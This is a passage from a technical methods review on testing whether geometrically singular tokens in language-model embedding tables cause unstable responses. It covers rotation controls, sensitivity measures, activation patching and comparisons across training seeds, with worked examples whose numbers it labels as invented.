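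Smoothing has the same feature, because its displacement is t(n̄ − e), which removes part of e. A control that simply adds a random vector removes nothing. The solution is to describe both edits as rotations. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotate a vector by an angle α towards a direction d with the formula

e(α) = cos α × e + sin α × ‖e‖ × d⊥/‖d⊥‖,

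where d⊥ is the part of d at right angles to e. The length stays the same, and the vector always moves by 2‖e‖ sin(α/2). Smoothing followed by restoring the length is a rotation towards n̄. The control is a rotation by the same angle towards something else, so both edits keep the same share of the original vector.

For the other direction, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim provide a strict template. They average 30 differences between randomly paired internal vectors to get a direction with the same statistical spread as real differences but no shared concept. Here, the researcher would average the differences between the rows of randomly paired regular tokens, rerun the test after each control rotation, and keep the rotations that leave the flag in place.

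One control direction is not enough, because sensitivity varies widely between directions. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured the response by KL divergence, the most responsive directions were up to about 70 times as sensitive as the least responsive. Mixing directions has a much smaller effect. They compared single directions with mixtures of two, and fitted an exponent that equals 2 if a mixture works as well as its parts. The median was 2.30 for directions that separate two concepts, and 2.02 for random differences. By their formula, an even mixture of two equally sensitive concept directions needs a displacement about 5% larger than either direction alone to produce the same response, so averaging neighbours could weaken an edit slightly.

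#### Dose and meaning

Testing several values of t gives a dose-response curve, which is more informative than a single edit. The researcher plots J against the angle for smoothing and the controls, and marks the angle at which the flag disappears. If J falls only under smoothing, and mostly near that angle, the geometry is worth investigating further. If both curves fall together, any move of that size has the same effect.

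The changes to an embedding should be comparable in size to natural distances. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024), Lee and Heimersheim moved internal vectors by up to 101, in a layer where two real vectors are about 82 apart on average. For embeddings, the natural comparison is the distance from the token to its synonyms.

A separate check should establish that the token still means the same thing. *Sensitivity Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) defines a change to a prompt as meaning-preserving if the distribution over possible interpretations stays about the same, and treats this as a property of the change, not of the model. People can judge this for paraphrases by reading them, but they can't read an edited vector, so the check has to rely on the model's own answers. It then risks being circular, because an unstable response could be mistaken for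 a loss of meaning.

To reduce that risk, the researcher can use questions that the unedited model answers with a large margin, such as "Is an ember hot or cold?", and keep them separate from the prompts used for J. The questions should cover every common sense of the word and some associations that the edit was not meant to affect. The researcher also decides in advance what share of the original answers must stay the same, such as 95%, and discards doses that fall below it.

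### Measuring local sensitivity

Smoothing makes large moves, but the idea that singular tokens mark steep places in the network is about small ones. Averaging the measure of local steepness given earlier over prompts and directions gives a token's local sensitivity:

s(v) = average of KL(p ‖ p_δ) / ‖δ‖²,

where p is the original next-token distribution and p_δ is the distribution after a small displacement δ of the token's row. A reasonable starting size for δ is 1% of the row's length. If halving δ changes s noticeably, the displacement is too large or rounding errors dominate.

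*Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (2026) makes a related measurement by adding random noise to the embedding of every token in a question and its response, then recording how much the probability of each response token varies. Each draw of noise can be used for the whole text, because each token's probability depends only on the tokens before it. But because the noise changes every embedding at once, the method cannot identify which token the output is sensitive to. A test of a singular token should add noise only at that token's position.

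Random noise can also miss the steepness that matters most. If two branches of the token shape cross, the network may be steep only in the direction from one branch to the other. Averaging over random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space would dilute that steep direction by a factor of 4,096. The researcher should also take small steps towards actual neighbours, including some from each cluster around the token. The largest value is worth reporting as well as the mean, because one steep direction is enough to make a token fragile.

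In the comparison with matched controls, the logarithm of the sensitivity ratio is easier to average than the difference, because sensitivity can vary by large factors. The same δ also turns a short row more than a long one, and dividing δ by the row's length before computing s removes this effect. If singular tokens have higher s both with and without this division, they probably mark steep places, whatever the cause of the steepness.

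### Flat regions and sudden jumps

A small nudge can give a misleading picture, because transformers often ignore small changes and then respond abruptly to slightly larger ones. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, showed this with pairs of prompts that differ only in the last word. They recorded the residual stream at that word after the first layer, giving a vector A for one prompt and B for the other. They then ran the first prompt with A replaced by a mixture and measured how far the network's final vector moved:

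d(α) = ‖F(A) − F(A + α(B − A))‖.

Here F is the rest of the network, and α takes 50 values from 0 to 1. In the small open model Qwen2-0.5B, they compared "The house at the end of the street was very" with the same prompt ending in "was in". As α increased, the output barely changed at first, then jumped, then barely changed again. When they compared "a cloud of mist" with "a cloud of dust", the output changed at a nearly constant rate. They call the areas where the output barely changes stable regions and suggest that similar prompts share one.

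Janiak and colleagues repeated the measurement on 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts. The jumps were sharper in larger models and later in training, while untrained networks gave nearly straight lines. They saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

Heimersheim and Mendel found flat areas in GPT-2 by rotating vectors in random directions. Around real internal vectors, the KL divergence barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°, while artificial random vectors had no flat area. In *Activation Plateaus* (2025), Shinkle and Heimersheim traced the effect in GPT-2 Large to each layer's feed-forward step, which processes each position separately. Holding the feed-forward outputs constant removed the flat areas, while holding the attention outputs constant made little difference. The flat areas built up gradually over the layers, and changes made earlier in the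 network led to sharper jumps.

These experiments changed vectors after the first layer or later, so they give only indirect evidence about the embedding table. But an embedding passes through every layer, so if the pattern continues, editing one should produce especially sharp jumps. The flat areas are not completely flat, though. Kozlowski and colleagues turned embeddings by only about 19° and still changed the models' answers.

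If most tokens lie well inside a flat area, s(v) will be close to zero for singular and regular tokens alike. The researcher should then also record the breaking angle, the smallest rotation at which the divergence exceeds a set threshold. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim set a separate threshold for each pair of directions, because some directions never reached a common one and others crossed it almost immediately. But a threshold that adapts to each token would hide the difference between singular and regular tokens. A common threshold is better, with tokens that never reach it counted as having a breaking angle above the largest one tested.

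Jumps can also distort a dose-response curve. As t increases, the vector may cross a boundary between stable regions at about the dose where the flag disappears, and the resulting jump would look like an effect of the geometry. Control rotations show how often such jumps occur anyway.

Smoothed vectors may also behave oddly simply because they are artificial. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) tested internal vectors built from directions that a separate tool had learned from the model. These vectors lacked the flat areas around real ones, even when they matched real vectors in several statistical properties. A smoothed embedding could have the same problem, which would make responses less stable and hide any benefit from removing the singular point.

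A more specific version of the instability claim is that singular tokens lie unusually close to the boundaries of stable regions, where a slight change could alter the model's response. If so, their breaking angles would be smaller than those of matched tokens. None of these studies tested this, but a test would require only rotations and a list of flagged tokens.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An untied model has a flagged token, "ember", with a p-value of 2 × 10⁻⁷, and a matched regular token, "twig". Over 200 pairs of wordings, J is 0.060 for "ember" and 0.040 for "twig", so responses are less stable with "ember" than with "twig".

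In the first swap test, replacing "ember" with "spark" lowers J from 0.060 to 0.041, while replacing "twig" with "stick" lowers it only from 0.040 to 0.039. Avoiding "ember" therefore makes responses steadier, though the reason is unclear.

The smoothing test uses the vectors from the earlier three-coordinate example, with "ember" at (1, 0, 0) and the two related tokens as its neighbours. For each dose, the researcher also makes 20 control rotations by the same angle and averages their J. If a control rotation would remove the flag, the researcher preserves it by moving the neighbours along with the token.

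| t | Angle | p-value after smoothing | Meaning questions answered as before | J after smoothing | J after control rotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 20 of 20 | 0.060 | 0.060 |
| 0.25 | 12° | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 20 of 20 | 0.054 | 0.055 |
| 0.5 | 28° | 0.08 | 19 of 20 | 0.045 | 0.046 |
| 0.75 | 48° | 0.3 | 11 of 20 | 0.090 | 0.085 |

At t = 0.5, the token is no longer flagged but keeps its meaning, and J has fallen by 0.015, or a quarter. The control rotations lower J almost as much without removing the flag, so only 0.001 of the fall is specific to smoothing. Without these controls, the result would look like a successful repair. The researcher discards the last dose because the model no longer treats the token as an ember.

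As expected, the neighbour edits change the p-values but not J. Respacing the neighbours of "ember" raises its p-value to 0.4 and leaves J at 0.060. Adding a kink to the neighbourhood of "twig" lowers its p-value to 10⁻⁶ and leaves J at 0.040.

Finally, the researcher measures local sensitivity with rotations of 2°, which move a vector of length 1 by 0.035, a squared distance of 0.0012. The average KL divergence is 0.00036 for "ember" and 0.00012 for "twig". Dividing these by the squared distance gives sensitivities of about 0.30 and 0.10. Rotations of 1° give nearly the same values, so 2° is small enough to measure local sensitivity.

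Most likely, "ember" lies in a steep place and moderate moves in most directions take it somewhere flatter. The flag may have marked the instability, but did not cause it. Testing whether flags mark instability in general requires repeating the sensitivity measurement for all the singular tokens and their controls.

### A proposal to remove singular points by design

Zhao (2025) proposes in *TokenBlowUp* to change how models store singular tokens. The idea comes from the blow-up, an operation in algebraic geometry that replaces a point with the set of all directions through it. Two lines that cross at the point leave it in different directions, so the operation separates them. Regular tokens would keep their fixed vectors. For a singular token, a small network would use the surrounding words to select a direction, ideally a different one for each sense of the word.

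The proposal is untested, and Zhao has withdrawn its latest version, dated 30 October 2025. The preceding version is purely theoretical, with no trained model and no measurement of stability. Its idea that singular points make outputs unstable comes from Robinson and colleagues.

The mathematics also has gaps. Zhao applies the blow-up to the whole space that contains the tokens. That space is smooth everywhere, even where a singular token lies, so the blow-up does the same thing at a flagged token as anywhere else. The main theorem states that every new point passes a test of constant dimension at all radii up to a chosen maximum, but the proof covers only sufficiently small radii. The proof also assumes that each new point has neighbours from just one cluster, which is most of what Zhao needs to show, and it counts neighbours in the new space without defining distances there.

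A working version might make a model more stable because a network that reads the context could help with any ambiguous word. To test for this, an experiment would have to give the same network to matched regular tokens and train both versions equally. If the regular tokens improved as much as the singular ones, the benefit would come from the added network, not from removing singular points.

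## Activation patching where singular tokens stand

Activation patching can trace how a change to a model's input at one position passes through the layers, which an embedding edit alone does not show. The researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies an internal state from one run into the other at a chosen layer and position, lets the model finish, and measures how much the output changes. The published experiments below used this method to study names, facts, sentiment and grammar. None of them used a test for singular points to choose positions, so the design for singular tokens is a proposal.

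### The procedure

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes activation patching as three runs. In the clean run, the researcher gives the model the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves its internal states. In the corrupted run, the prompt is "The Colosseum is in". The patched run repeats the corrupted prompt but replaces one internal state with the matching state from the clean run. If the model now outputs "Paris", that state carries the information about the landmark.

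For singular tokens, the clean prompt contains a matched regular token, and the corrupted prompt contains the singular token in the same slot. For example, if "donor" is flagged as singular, the clean prompt could be "The hospital wrote to the tenant about the delay". Both words must be single tokens. If "tenant" took two, every later word would shift by one position and the patch would put states in the wrong places. The researcher then overwrites the residual stream at the slot, first before layer 1, then after layer 1, and so on, with a separate run for each patch.

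The measure is again J, the average Jensen-Shannon divergence between the responses to two wordings. Each wording receives the state from the regular token's run on the same wording. The normalised effect is

effect = (J patched − J corrupted) / (J clean − J corrupted).

An effect of 1 means the patch makes the prompt with the singular token as stable as the one with the regular token, and 0 means it changes nothing. If the two tokens have almost the same J, the denominator is close to zero and the ratio is meaningless, so it is better to average J over many prompts before dividing.

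Some researchers corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to a token's embedding instead of replacing the token with another word. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL. The peak effect of patching the middle layers was two to five times as large with noise as with real words. In a separate task, noise made one attention head look harmful, although earlier work had found it helpful. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the model into states that never occur in normal use. Real tokens are also better here because a noisy embedding can't usefully be classed as singular or regular.

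### A case with numbers

The J values in this example are invented. In the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers, J is 0.050 for "donor" and 0.030 for "tenant". The researcher patches either the slot or the last position of the prompt, where the model predicts the next token.

| Patch made | J, slot patched | Effect | J, last position patched | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before layer 1 | 0.030 | 1 | 0.050 | 0 |
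| After layer 3 | 0.034 | 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.05 |
| After layer 6 | 0.044 | 0.3 | 0.043 | 0.35 |
| After layer 9 | 0.049 | 0.05 | 0.033 | 0.85 |
| After layer 12 | 0.050 | 0 | 0.030 | 1 |

The results in the first and last rows are known in advance. Before layer 1, the prompts differ only at the slot, so patching it has the same effect as typing "tenant" or swapping the embedding. After layer 12, the model uses only the last position, so patching the slot has no effect.

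Patching adds the rows between them to what an embedding edit shows. Here, the effect at the slot falls from 0.8 to 0.3 between layers 3 and 6, so later positions receive most of the relevant information about the token in those layers. After layer 6, the slot and the last position together account for only 0.65. The rest comes from the words between them or appears only when several positions are patched at once.

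Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that copying the activations at every position of one layer between prompts of equal length always gives exactly the total effect. This limits what patching can show about context. If the two prompts have different values of J, the whole difference is present in every layer, and context has only moved it between positions. If context had removed the difference, the two values of J would be equal and there would be no effect to normalise.

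The theorem doesn't apply to single positions, where an effect can exceed 1. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that copying Pythia-410m's states at an adjective and a verb in a movie review restored about 120% of the total effect at layers 14 and 15. A mixture of two runs can therefore move the output further than either run alone, so an effect of 1.2 at the slot would not be evidence of an unusually strong singular point.

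The curve for "donor" also needs a comparison, because patching traces every difference between "donor" and "tenant", including meaning. The researcher should draw the same curve for pairs of regular tokens whose J values differ by a similar amount. If those curves fall in the same layers, the path from slot to output is the ordinary one for any word.

### Sufficient and necessary states

The patch in the example copies a regular state into the prompt with the singular token. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) call this denoising in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. It tests whether the copied state is sufficient to restore the clean behaviour, which here is the more stable response. Noising does the reverse and copies the state of "donor" into the prompt about the tenant. If J rises, the regular state at that position was necessary for the stability.

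Before layer 1, the two directions mirror each other, because each patch turns one prompt into the other. In later layers they can disagree. For example, both the slot and the next word, "about", might carry the difference between the prompts after layer 6. If the response is stable only when both positions hold regular states, damaging either one raises J, but restoring only one does not lower it. If one regular state is enough, restoring either one lowers J, but damaging only one does not raise it. A researcher who runs only one direction could therefore miss both positions.

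Noising can also understate an effect because other parts of a model sometimes compensate for a damaged one. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which this compensation hid about 70% of the effect.

Neither direction of patching shows where an effect begins. The state after layer 9 contains the results of the nine layers before it, so copying it can restore the behaviour even if the cause lies in layer 2. Heimersheim and Nanda advise patching the residual stream first, then smaller components. If the effect moves out of the token's position between layers 3 and 6, for example, the researcher can patch the attention heads in those layers one at a time.

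### The geometric test inside the network

Patching shows which activations carry the difference in stability, but not whether the token is still singular once the model has processed its context. To test that, the researcher can rerun the geometric test on the residual stream. The researcher puts each token in the vocabulary into the same slot, for example after "The hospital wrote to the", and saves the state at that slot after each layer. For GPT-2, this takes 50,257 runs on prompts of about six tokens. The saved states from each layer form a cloud with one point per token, like the embedding table.

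We can use the cloud before layer 1 to check the code. GPT-2 adds the same position vector to every row in the slot, which leaves all distances unchanged, so the flags must match those from the table.

There is reason to expect true singular points to survive the layers. With the context fixed, the state after any layer is a smooth function of the token's embedding. If that function also has a smooth inverse near a point, it maps crossings to crossings and cusps to cusps. The layers can therefore remove a singular point only where they have no smooth inverse, for example where they flatten the direction that separates two branches. This argument does not apply to tokens flagged by chance or because of the hub of short rows.

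The result would still need careful interpretation, because the layers also stretch distances. A test that uses a limited number of neighbours can miss a real crossing, or continue to flag a bend that remains tight enough. Chance alone would also produce about 600 flags over GPT-2's 12 layers. The researcher should therefore follow only the tokens already on the list and their matched controls, and repeat the test in several sentences.

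The two methods are more useful together. In the invented example, the output hardly depends on the slot after layer 9. If "donor" were regular up to that point and singular only in the last layers, its singularity there could not explain the instability.

### Whole states and erased information

Patching a whole state cannot isolate the effect of geometry, because the patch also replaces the word's meaning, its grammatical role and everything else the model has computed at that position.

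The argument from absent neighbours also applies to activation patching. In an untied model, moving the embedding rows of tokens that are absent from the prompt can change whether a token is flagged as singular in any layer's cloud, but it doesn't change any state in the model's run on that prompt. A patch between runs on two prompts that both lack the moved tokens therefore has the same effect whether or not the token is flagged.

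Even a large patching effect can be misleading, because it may come from destroying information rather than supplying better information. Dahiya and Blondin (2026) give an example from Pythia models in *Copying Before Suppression*. They used prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary", and measured the score of the correct name minus the score of the repeated one. In layers 3 to 5 of the 160-million-parameter model, they replaced the residual stream at the second "John" with the state from a prompt that had "Alice" there.

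| Checkpoint | Score difference before | After the "Alice" state | After a random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 2,000 | −0.753 | +0.200 | +0.167 |
| End of training | +3.790 | −0.333 | −0.336 |

The same replacement improved the measure by 0.953 early in training and worsened it by 4.123 at the end. The effect also reversed on 34 hand-written prompts with more varied grammar, going from +0.882 to −2.150. Replacing the states at three other positions also had large effects, but none of those changed sign.

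The random vectors had the same length as the states they replaced and contained no name, yet they had almost exactly the same effect as the "Alice" state. The change therefore came from losing the original state. Without it, the model had little preference between the names at either checkpoint, which improved the result when it had preferred the wrong name and worsened it when it had preferred the right one.

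J has the same weakness. A patch that erases the token's meaning may leave the model with a vague prediction for both wordings. J then falls because the two predictions are similar, and the patch looks like a repair. One check is to patch in a random vector of equal length and see whether J falls as much. Another is to measure how far the patched next-token distribution lies from the regular token's, because a real repair should bring the two close together.

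The reversal also means that a patching result applies only to the checkpoint tested. Training can change the route that information takes through the model as well as the sign of the effect. According to *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), Pythia-1b carries information about whether a subject is singular or plural mainly through an attention head in layer 15 early in training, and later through one in layer 13. A layer-by-layer patching curve for "donor" could shift in the same way without any change in the geometry.

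### States the network never produces

A patched run combines the state at one token position from one prompt with the states at the surrounding positions from another. Each state comes from a real run, but the model may never produce that combination. Editing only part of a state may also create a vector unlike any the model produces.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that three common intervention methods produced such unnatural states. It also uses a small circuit to show how an unnatural state can give the expected answer for the wrong reason. The circuit takes four numbers as input and has three hidden units, each of which stays at zero unless its input is positive. If the total is above zero, the answer is class A.

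| Class | Natural states |
|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) |
| B | (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) |

The average of class A minus the average of class B is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this to the first B state gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the circuit outputs A. But this output comes entirely from the third hidden unit, which is inactive for all four natural states, so the edit doesn't use either of the routes by which the circuit normally detects class A.

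Smoothing a state inside the network carries the same risk, because the smoothed state is also an average of real states. If moving the state of "donor" towards its neighbours lowers J, the improvement may come from a part of the network that the model doesn't use when it processes normal text.

Grant and colleagues call an edited state's deviation from natural states harmless if it doesn't affect the rest of the network, although whether it counts as harmless depends on the claim being tested. A deviation can also look harmless in one context and change the answer in another. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far the edited states lie from natural ones and repeating the edit in different contexts. For "donor", the researcher can compare the distance from each edited state to its nearest natural state with the usual distance between natural neighbours in that layer.

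### Patching a single direction

Whole states carry too much other information, so an experiment can patch only the part that seems to hold the geometry. At a crossing, this part might be the direction that separates the two branches. The patch would then replace the state's component along that direction and leave the rest unchanged.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can work even if the model does not use the direction. They combine two directions:

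v = (v_disconnected + v_dormant) / √2.

The first differs between the prompts, but no later part of the network uses it. The second can change the output but has the same value in both prompts.

Suppose a state consists of two numbers. The first is 1 for the regular token and −1 for the singular token, and it does not affect the output. The second is 0 for both tokens, and the output equals this number. Copying the whole state from the regular run into the singular run changes (−1, 0) to (1, 0), and the output stays at 0. Copying only the component along v = (1, 1)/√2 changes (−1, 0) to (0, 1), and the output rises to 1. A researcher who ran only the second patch would conclude that v carries the difference between the tokens, although the output does not depend on that difference.

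Patching along the other diagonal, (1, −1)/√2, changes the state to (0, −1) and lowers the output to −1. The two partial effects add up to 0, which is the effect of patching the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that the effects of any set of perpendicular parts add up in this way, as long as the changes are small enough to treat the network as linear. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts move the output in the opposite direction.

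Patching a direction that was trained to have a large effect is likely to move the output further than patching the whole state. Distributed alignment search, a widely used method, learns the direction that best moves the output towards a chosen answer. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, Tanyel and Ayvaz found that patching the learned direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as patching the whole state. When they trained the direction to match the whole-state effect instead of rewarding larger effects, most of the excess disappeared.

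Researchers disagree about how to interpret such cases. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge an equivalent description, in which the model really holds the information in two places whose effects cancel. They find this implausible because their results suggest that many layers would have to contain such a pair. Tanyel and Ayvaz note that Wu and colleagues dispute the dormant-pathway interpretation.

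Makelov and colleagues also argue that the residual stream is less prone to the illusion than the inside of a feed-forward step, where the network ignores many directions. But Tanyel and Ayvaz worked in the residual stream and still found inflated effects at most positions. A practical way to check for this with singular tokens is to patch the whole state at the same layer and position. If patching a learned direction lowers J by 0.030 and patching the whole state lowers it by only 0.010, the 0.030 does not measure the singular token's contribution.

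### Positions with extreme norms

Some positions have internal vectors far longer than the rest, which can spoil a patching experiment on singular tokens. Wang, Zhang and Salzmann (2025), in *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models*, studied these vectors in many open models. In LLaMA2-7B, the feed-forward step of layer 2 raises the average length of the first token's vector from 3.49 to 932. The vector stays long until layer 31, which shrinks it. The first full stop in a text behaves the same way. These long vectors all point in nearly the same direction, about 3° apart on average.

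Singular defects are not singular points, despite their name. Almost any token develops a long vector when it comes first in the prompt, and most do not when they come second. But a singular token has the same position in the embedding table wherever it appears in the prompt.

Wang and colleagues found that a vector grows unusually long when it has a large component along one particular direction just before the feed-forward step. In a causal test, they removed that component in LLaMA2-7B. The long vectors disappeared, and the model produced random text.

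The choice of replacement matters here too. Sun and colleagues, who named these extreme values massive activations in 2024, found that setting a handful of them to zero ruined the model's predictions, but setting them to their average left its performance almost unchanged. So the model's performance depends on the values being large, but very little on how they vary from text to text. Someone who had only tried setting them to zero might have concluded that they carry important information about each text.

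The trigger for a long vector is a property of the vector itself, and a layer of the network responds to it directly. No layer can respond this way to a token's singularity, which also depends on the other vectors in the table.

The slot should come several words into the prompt and should not hold the first full stop. Otherwise the states of "donor" and "tenant" could both become long vectors in almost the same direction, which would hide the difference between them. The researcher should also check vector lengths before running the geometric test on a layer, since a few extreme vectors could distort the distances the test uses.

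### Repairing glitch tokens as a trial run

Glitch tokens are a known fault on which to test activation patching. *GlitchProber* (2024), a method for detecting and repairing them, corrects abnormal values in a model's middle layers without changing the embeddings. Any token it repairs still has the same neighbours in the embedding table, so an isolated embedding does not make bad behaviour inevitable.

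An activation patching experiment could use "taxp", one of Pythia's under-trained tokens. The researcher first runs the model on the same text with "taxp" split into "tax" and "p". The state at "p" is computed with "tax" in context, so it should represent the whole string. The researcher copies that state into the position of "taxp" at each layer in turn and checks whether the model can now repeat the string, accepting any way of splitting it into tokens. Copying in the state of another fragment would not fix the failure, because the model would then repeat that fragment instead. As a control, the researcher copies in the state from a different string that also ends in "p".

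If only the matching state works, the model failed because it lacked information about the string, not because of the table's shape. If the patch fails at every layer, the copied state may not hold the whole string, or the method may not be sensitive enough. A researcher should resolve this before drawing conclusions from a null result for singular tokens.

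## Repeating the test across seeds, models and training changes

The experiments so far take place inside one trained model. GPT-2's 68 flagged tokens are not independent tests of a claim about language models, because the same weights process all of them, and those weights come from one set of random starting values and one ordering of the training text. If that training run happened to leave part of the vocabulary hard to handle, dozens of flagged tokens could show the effect together. A general claim needs several training runs, each counted as one observation.

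Suppose the difference in stability between singular and regular tokens varies between runs with a standard deviation of σ_run, and between tokens within a run with a standard deviation of σ_token. The average over R runs with n tokens each has a standard error of

√(σ_run²/R + σ_token²/(Rn)).

Adding tokens shrinks only the second term. If σ_token is 1 and σ_run is 0.2, one run with 68 tokens gives a standard error of 0.23, and adding more tokens to that run cannot bring it below 0.2. Ten runs with seven tokens each give a standard error of 0.14.

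Some effects vary much more between runs than others. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) compares training a 3-billion-parameter model with and without an extra first phase on artificial data. The comparison was repeated with three seeds, the numbers that start the random number generator. The extra phase raised the average score on a set of tasks by 1.7 to 1.9 points with every seed. Its effect on BLiMP, a test of grammar, ranged from −0.3 to +0.9, so a single run could have suggested either a loss or a gain. Nobody knows whether an effect of singular tokens would be as consistent as the effect on the average score or as variable as the effect on BLiMP.

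### Whether the flags recur

The label itself should also recur, or at least differ between runs for a reason. According to Robinson and colleagues, Llemma7B and Mistral7B share a vocabulary, but no readable token is on both lists. At most one match could be hidden among the Cyrillic tokens, which the preprint doesn't print. If the two lists, of 33 and 40 tokens, were random draws from the vocabulary, the expected overlap would be

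33 × 40 / 32,016 ≈ 0.04 tokens.

The observed overlap is therefore what chance would produce. Anyone who repeats the count should first compare the two released tokenizers, because a token in only one vocabulary cannot match.

Only one readable token, "assumes", appears on two of the four models' lists, those for GPT-2 and Mistral7B. Random lists would give at most 0.29 matches on average across the six pairs of models, so at least one match would occur by chance up to a quarter of the time.

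Robinson and colleagues interpret the differences as a fingerprint that training leaves on each model's embedding table. This is plausible, and *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) cites work in which language models retained a trace of their training seed. The differences could also be noise. The counts for Llemma7B and Mistral7B are close to what chance alone would give, and false positives would fall on different tokens in each model. Either explanation would produce lists with no tokens in common, so the published lists are not enough to tell which is correct.

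Two models can have the same singular tokens even if the lists of tokens detected in each don't overlap, because the test may miss most of them. Suppose 100 tokens were singular in both models and the test detected each with a probability of one in ten, independently in each model. Each list would contain about 10 of these tokens, with an average of one on both lists and a 37% chance of none. If the models instead shared 20 singular tokens and the test detected each with a probability of one half, the chance of no overlap would be only 0.3%.

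A researcher can distinguish the two readings by measuring how repeatable the test is within one model. To do this, they randomly split the other tokens into two halves and compute each token's singularity score twice, once from its neighbours in each half. The correlation between the two sets of scores is the test's reliability, ρ. They then compute the correlation r between the scores from two models, using opposite halves so that the same neighbours don't affect both. If the test is equally reliable in both models, r/ρ estimates how similar their underlying geometry is.

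If ρ is 0.8 and r is 0.1, the ratio is about 0.13, so each model has its own repeatable pattern, as expected under the fingerprint reading. If both are 0.1, the geometry recurs but the test measures it unreliably. If ρ is close to zero, the list is mostly noise and an experiment on behaviour would be premature. Halving the table makes the scores noisier, so the full test's reliability should be somewhat higher than ρ.

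### Model families that differ only in seed

Llemma7B and Mistral7B are a poor pair for this comparison because they had different training data and purposes. Runs that differ only in their seed are better. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) released 45 new runs of the smaller Pythia models for this kind of work, adding to the existing five. It also describes three earlier collections: the MultiBERTs, a set of GPT-2 runs from 2021 and a set of Llama-2-7B runs from 2024.

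| Collection | Runs | Parameters | Main limitation here |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyPythias | 10 at each of 5 sizes | 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million | No larger models |
| GPT-2 runs | 10 in total | 124 and 355 million | Few runs per size |
| MultiBERTs | 25 | One size | Models fill in missing words and do not continue a text |
| Llama-2-7B runs | 10 | 7 billion | Not publicly available |

*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) uses two more public model families with independent seeds, DataDecide and Delphi. The GPT-2 runs are still worth including because GPT-2 is the tied model and the only published case with clearly more flags than expected by chance.

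PolyPythias is the most practical starting point. Each run has 154 checkpoints, so a researcher can also see when a flag appears during training. All runs train on the Pile, but the seed changes both the starting weights and how the software shuffles and packs documents into training sequences, so a difference between two runs could come from either. Van der Wal and colleagues found only moderate agreement between seeds on multiple-choice questions, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They also identified seeds 3 and 4 of the 410-million-parameter model as outliers because their training loss spiked. A researcher should decide how to treat these runs before looking at any results for singular tokens.

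The basic experiment runs the same detector on all ten tables of one size, chooses matched controls within each run, and measures J on the same prompts. Each run gives one number, the average J of its singular tokens minus that of their controls. With ten numbers, a test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting an average effect about as large as its standard deviation between runs. The result supports a claim about this type of model, though it is less impressive than a p-value from hundreds of tokens. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) uses a similar plan to study how attention heads handle ambiguous words. The researchers ran their main analysis on two Pythia models, then repeated it on nine seeds of the smaller one.

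A mixed result is quite likely. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) mapped tokens by their relation to the attention heads in four seeds of a small model. The overall shape of the map was very similar in all four. A feature called the spacing fin also appeared in every seed, but it formed by tokens breaking away from the main body in only two. These maps don't describe the embedding table, but singular tokens could also be partly consistent across seeds, with a similar number in every run but different tokens each time.

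Alternatives that need less compute than independent runs are less useful. One is to train a model part of the way and then continue it several times with different data orders. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that such branches disagree less with one another the more training they share, and the branches would also inherit much of the same embedding table. Using a larger model does not replace independent runs either. In Pythia, the measure of disagreement between seeds is proportional to N^(−0.138), where N is the number of parameters, so making the model ten times as large reduces it by only 27%.

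#### Disagreement between runs is a different outcome

Seed families also allow a clean test of the prediction that different models will respond differently to irregular tokens, because runs that share a tokenizer have next-token distributions that can be compared directly. This test measures the divergence between two runs on one prompt, whereas J compares two wordings within one run. A word could score high on one measure and low on the other, for example if each run responds consistently across wordings but the runs represent the word differently.

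Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, provide a baseline for how much seeds differ. They measured the Kullback-Leibler divergence between five PolyPythias seeds at each model size, on text containing 4,662 tokens. The runs agreed more when the next token was common or a function word such as "the" than when it was rare or a content word. For rare tokens, the runs disagreed more after training than before it. These results concern the token being predicted, so they don't show that rare words in a prompt have the same effect. But a prompt about a rare subject tends to continue with rare words, so the results do make token frequency an obvious rival explanation to singular points.

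### The crossover design

Differences between the lists can help rule out other explanations. Suppose that, in two Pythia runs with the same data and tokenizer, the test flags "chairman" only in run A and "collector" only in run B. If singularity goes with instability, "chairman" should be less stable in A and "collector" less stable in B. The prompts and each word's spelling, English senses and training frequency are the same in both runs, so none of these can explain such a reversal by itself. The comparison also controls for any other property that belongs to the word and not to the run, even if nobody thought to match it.

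The following values of J are invented.

| Word | Run A | Run B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "chairman" | 0.056 (flagged) | 0.040 | 0.016 |
| "collector" | 0.044 | 0.048 (flagged) | −0.004 |

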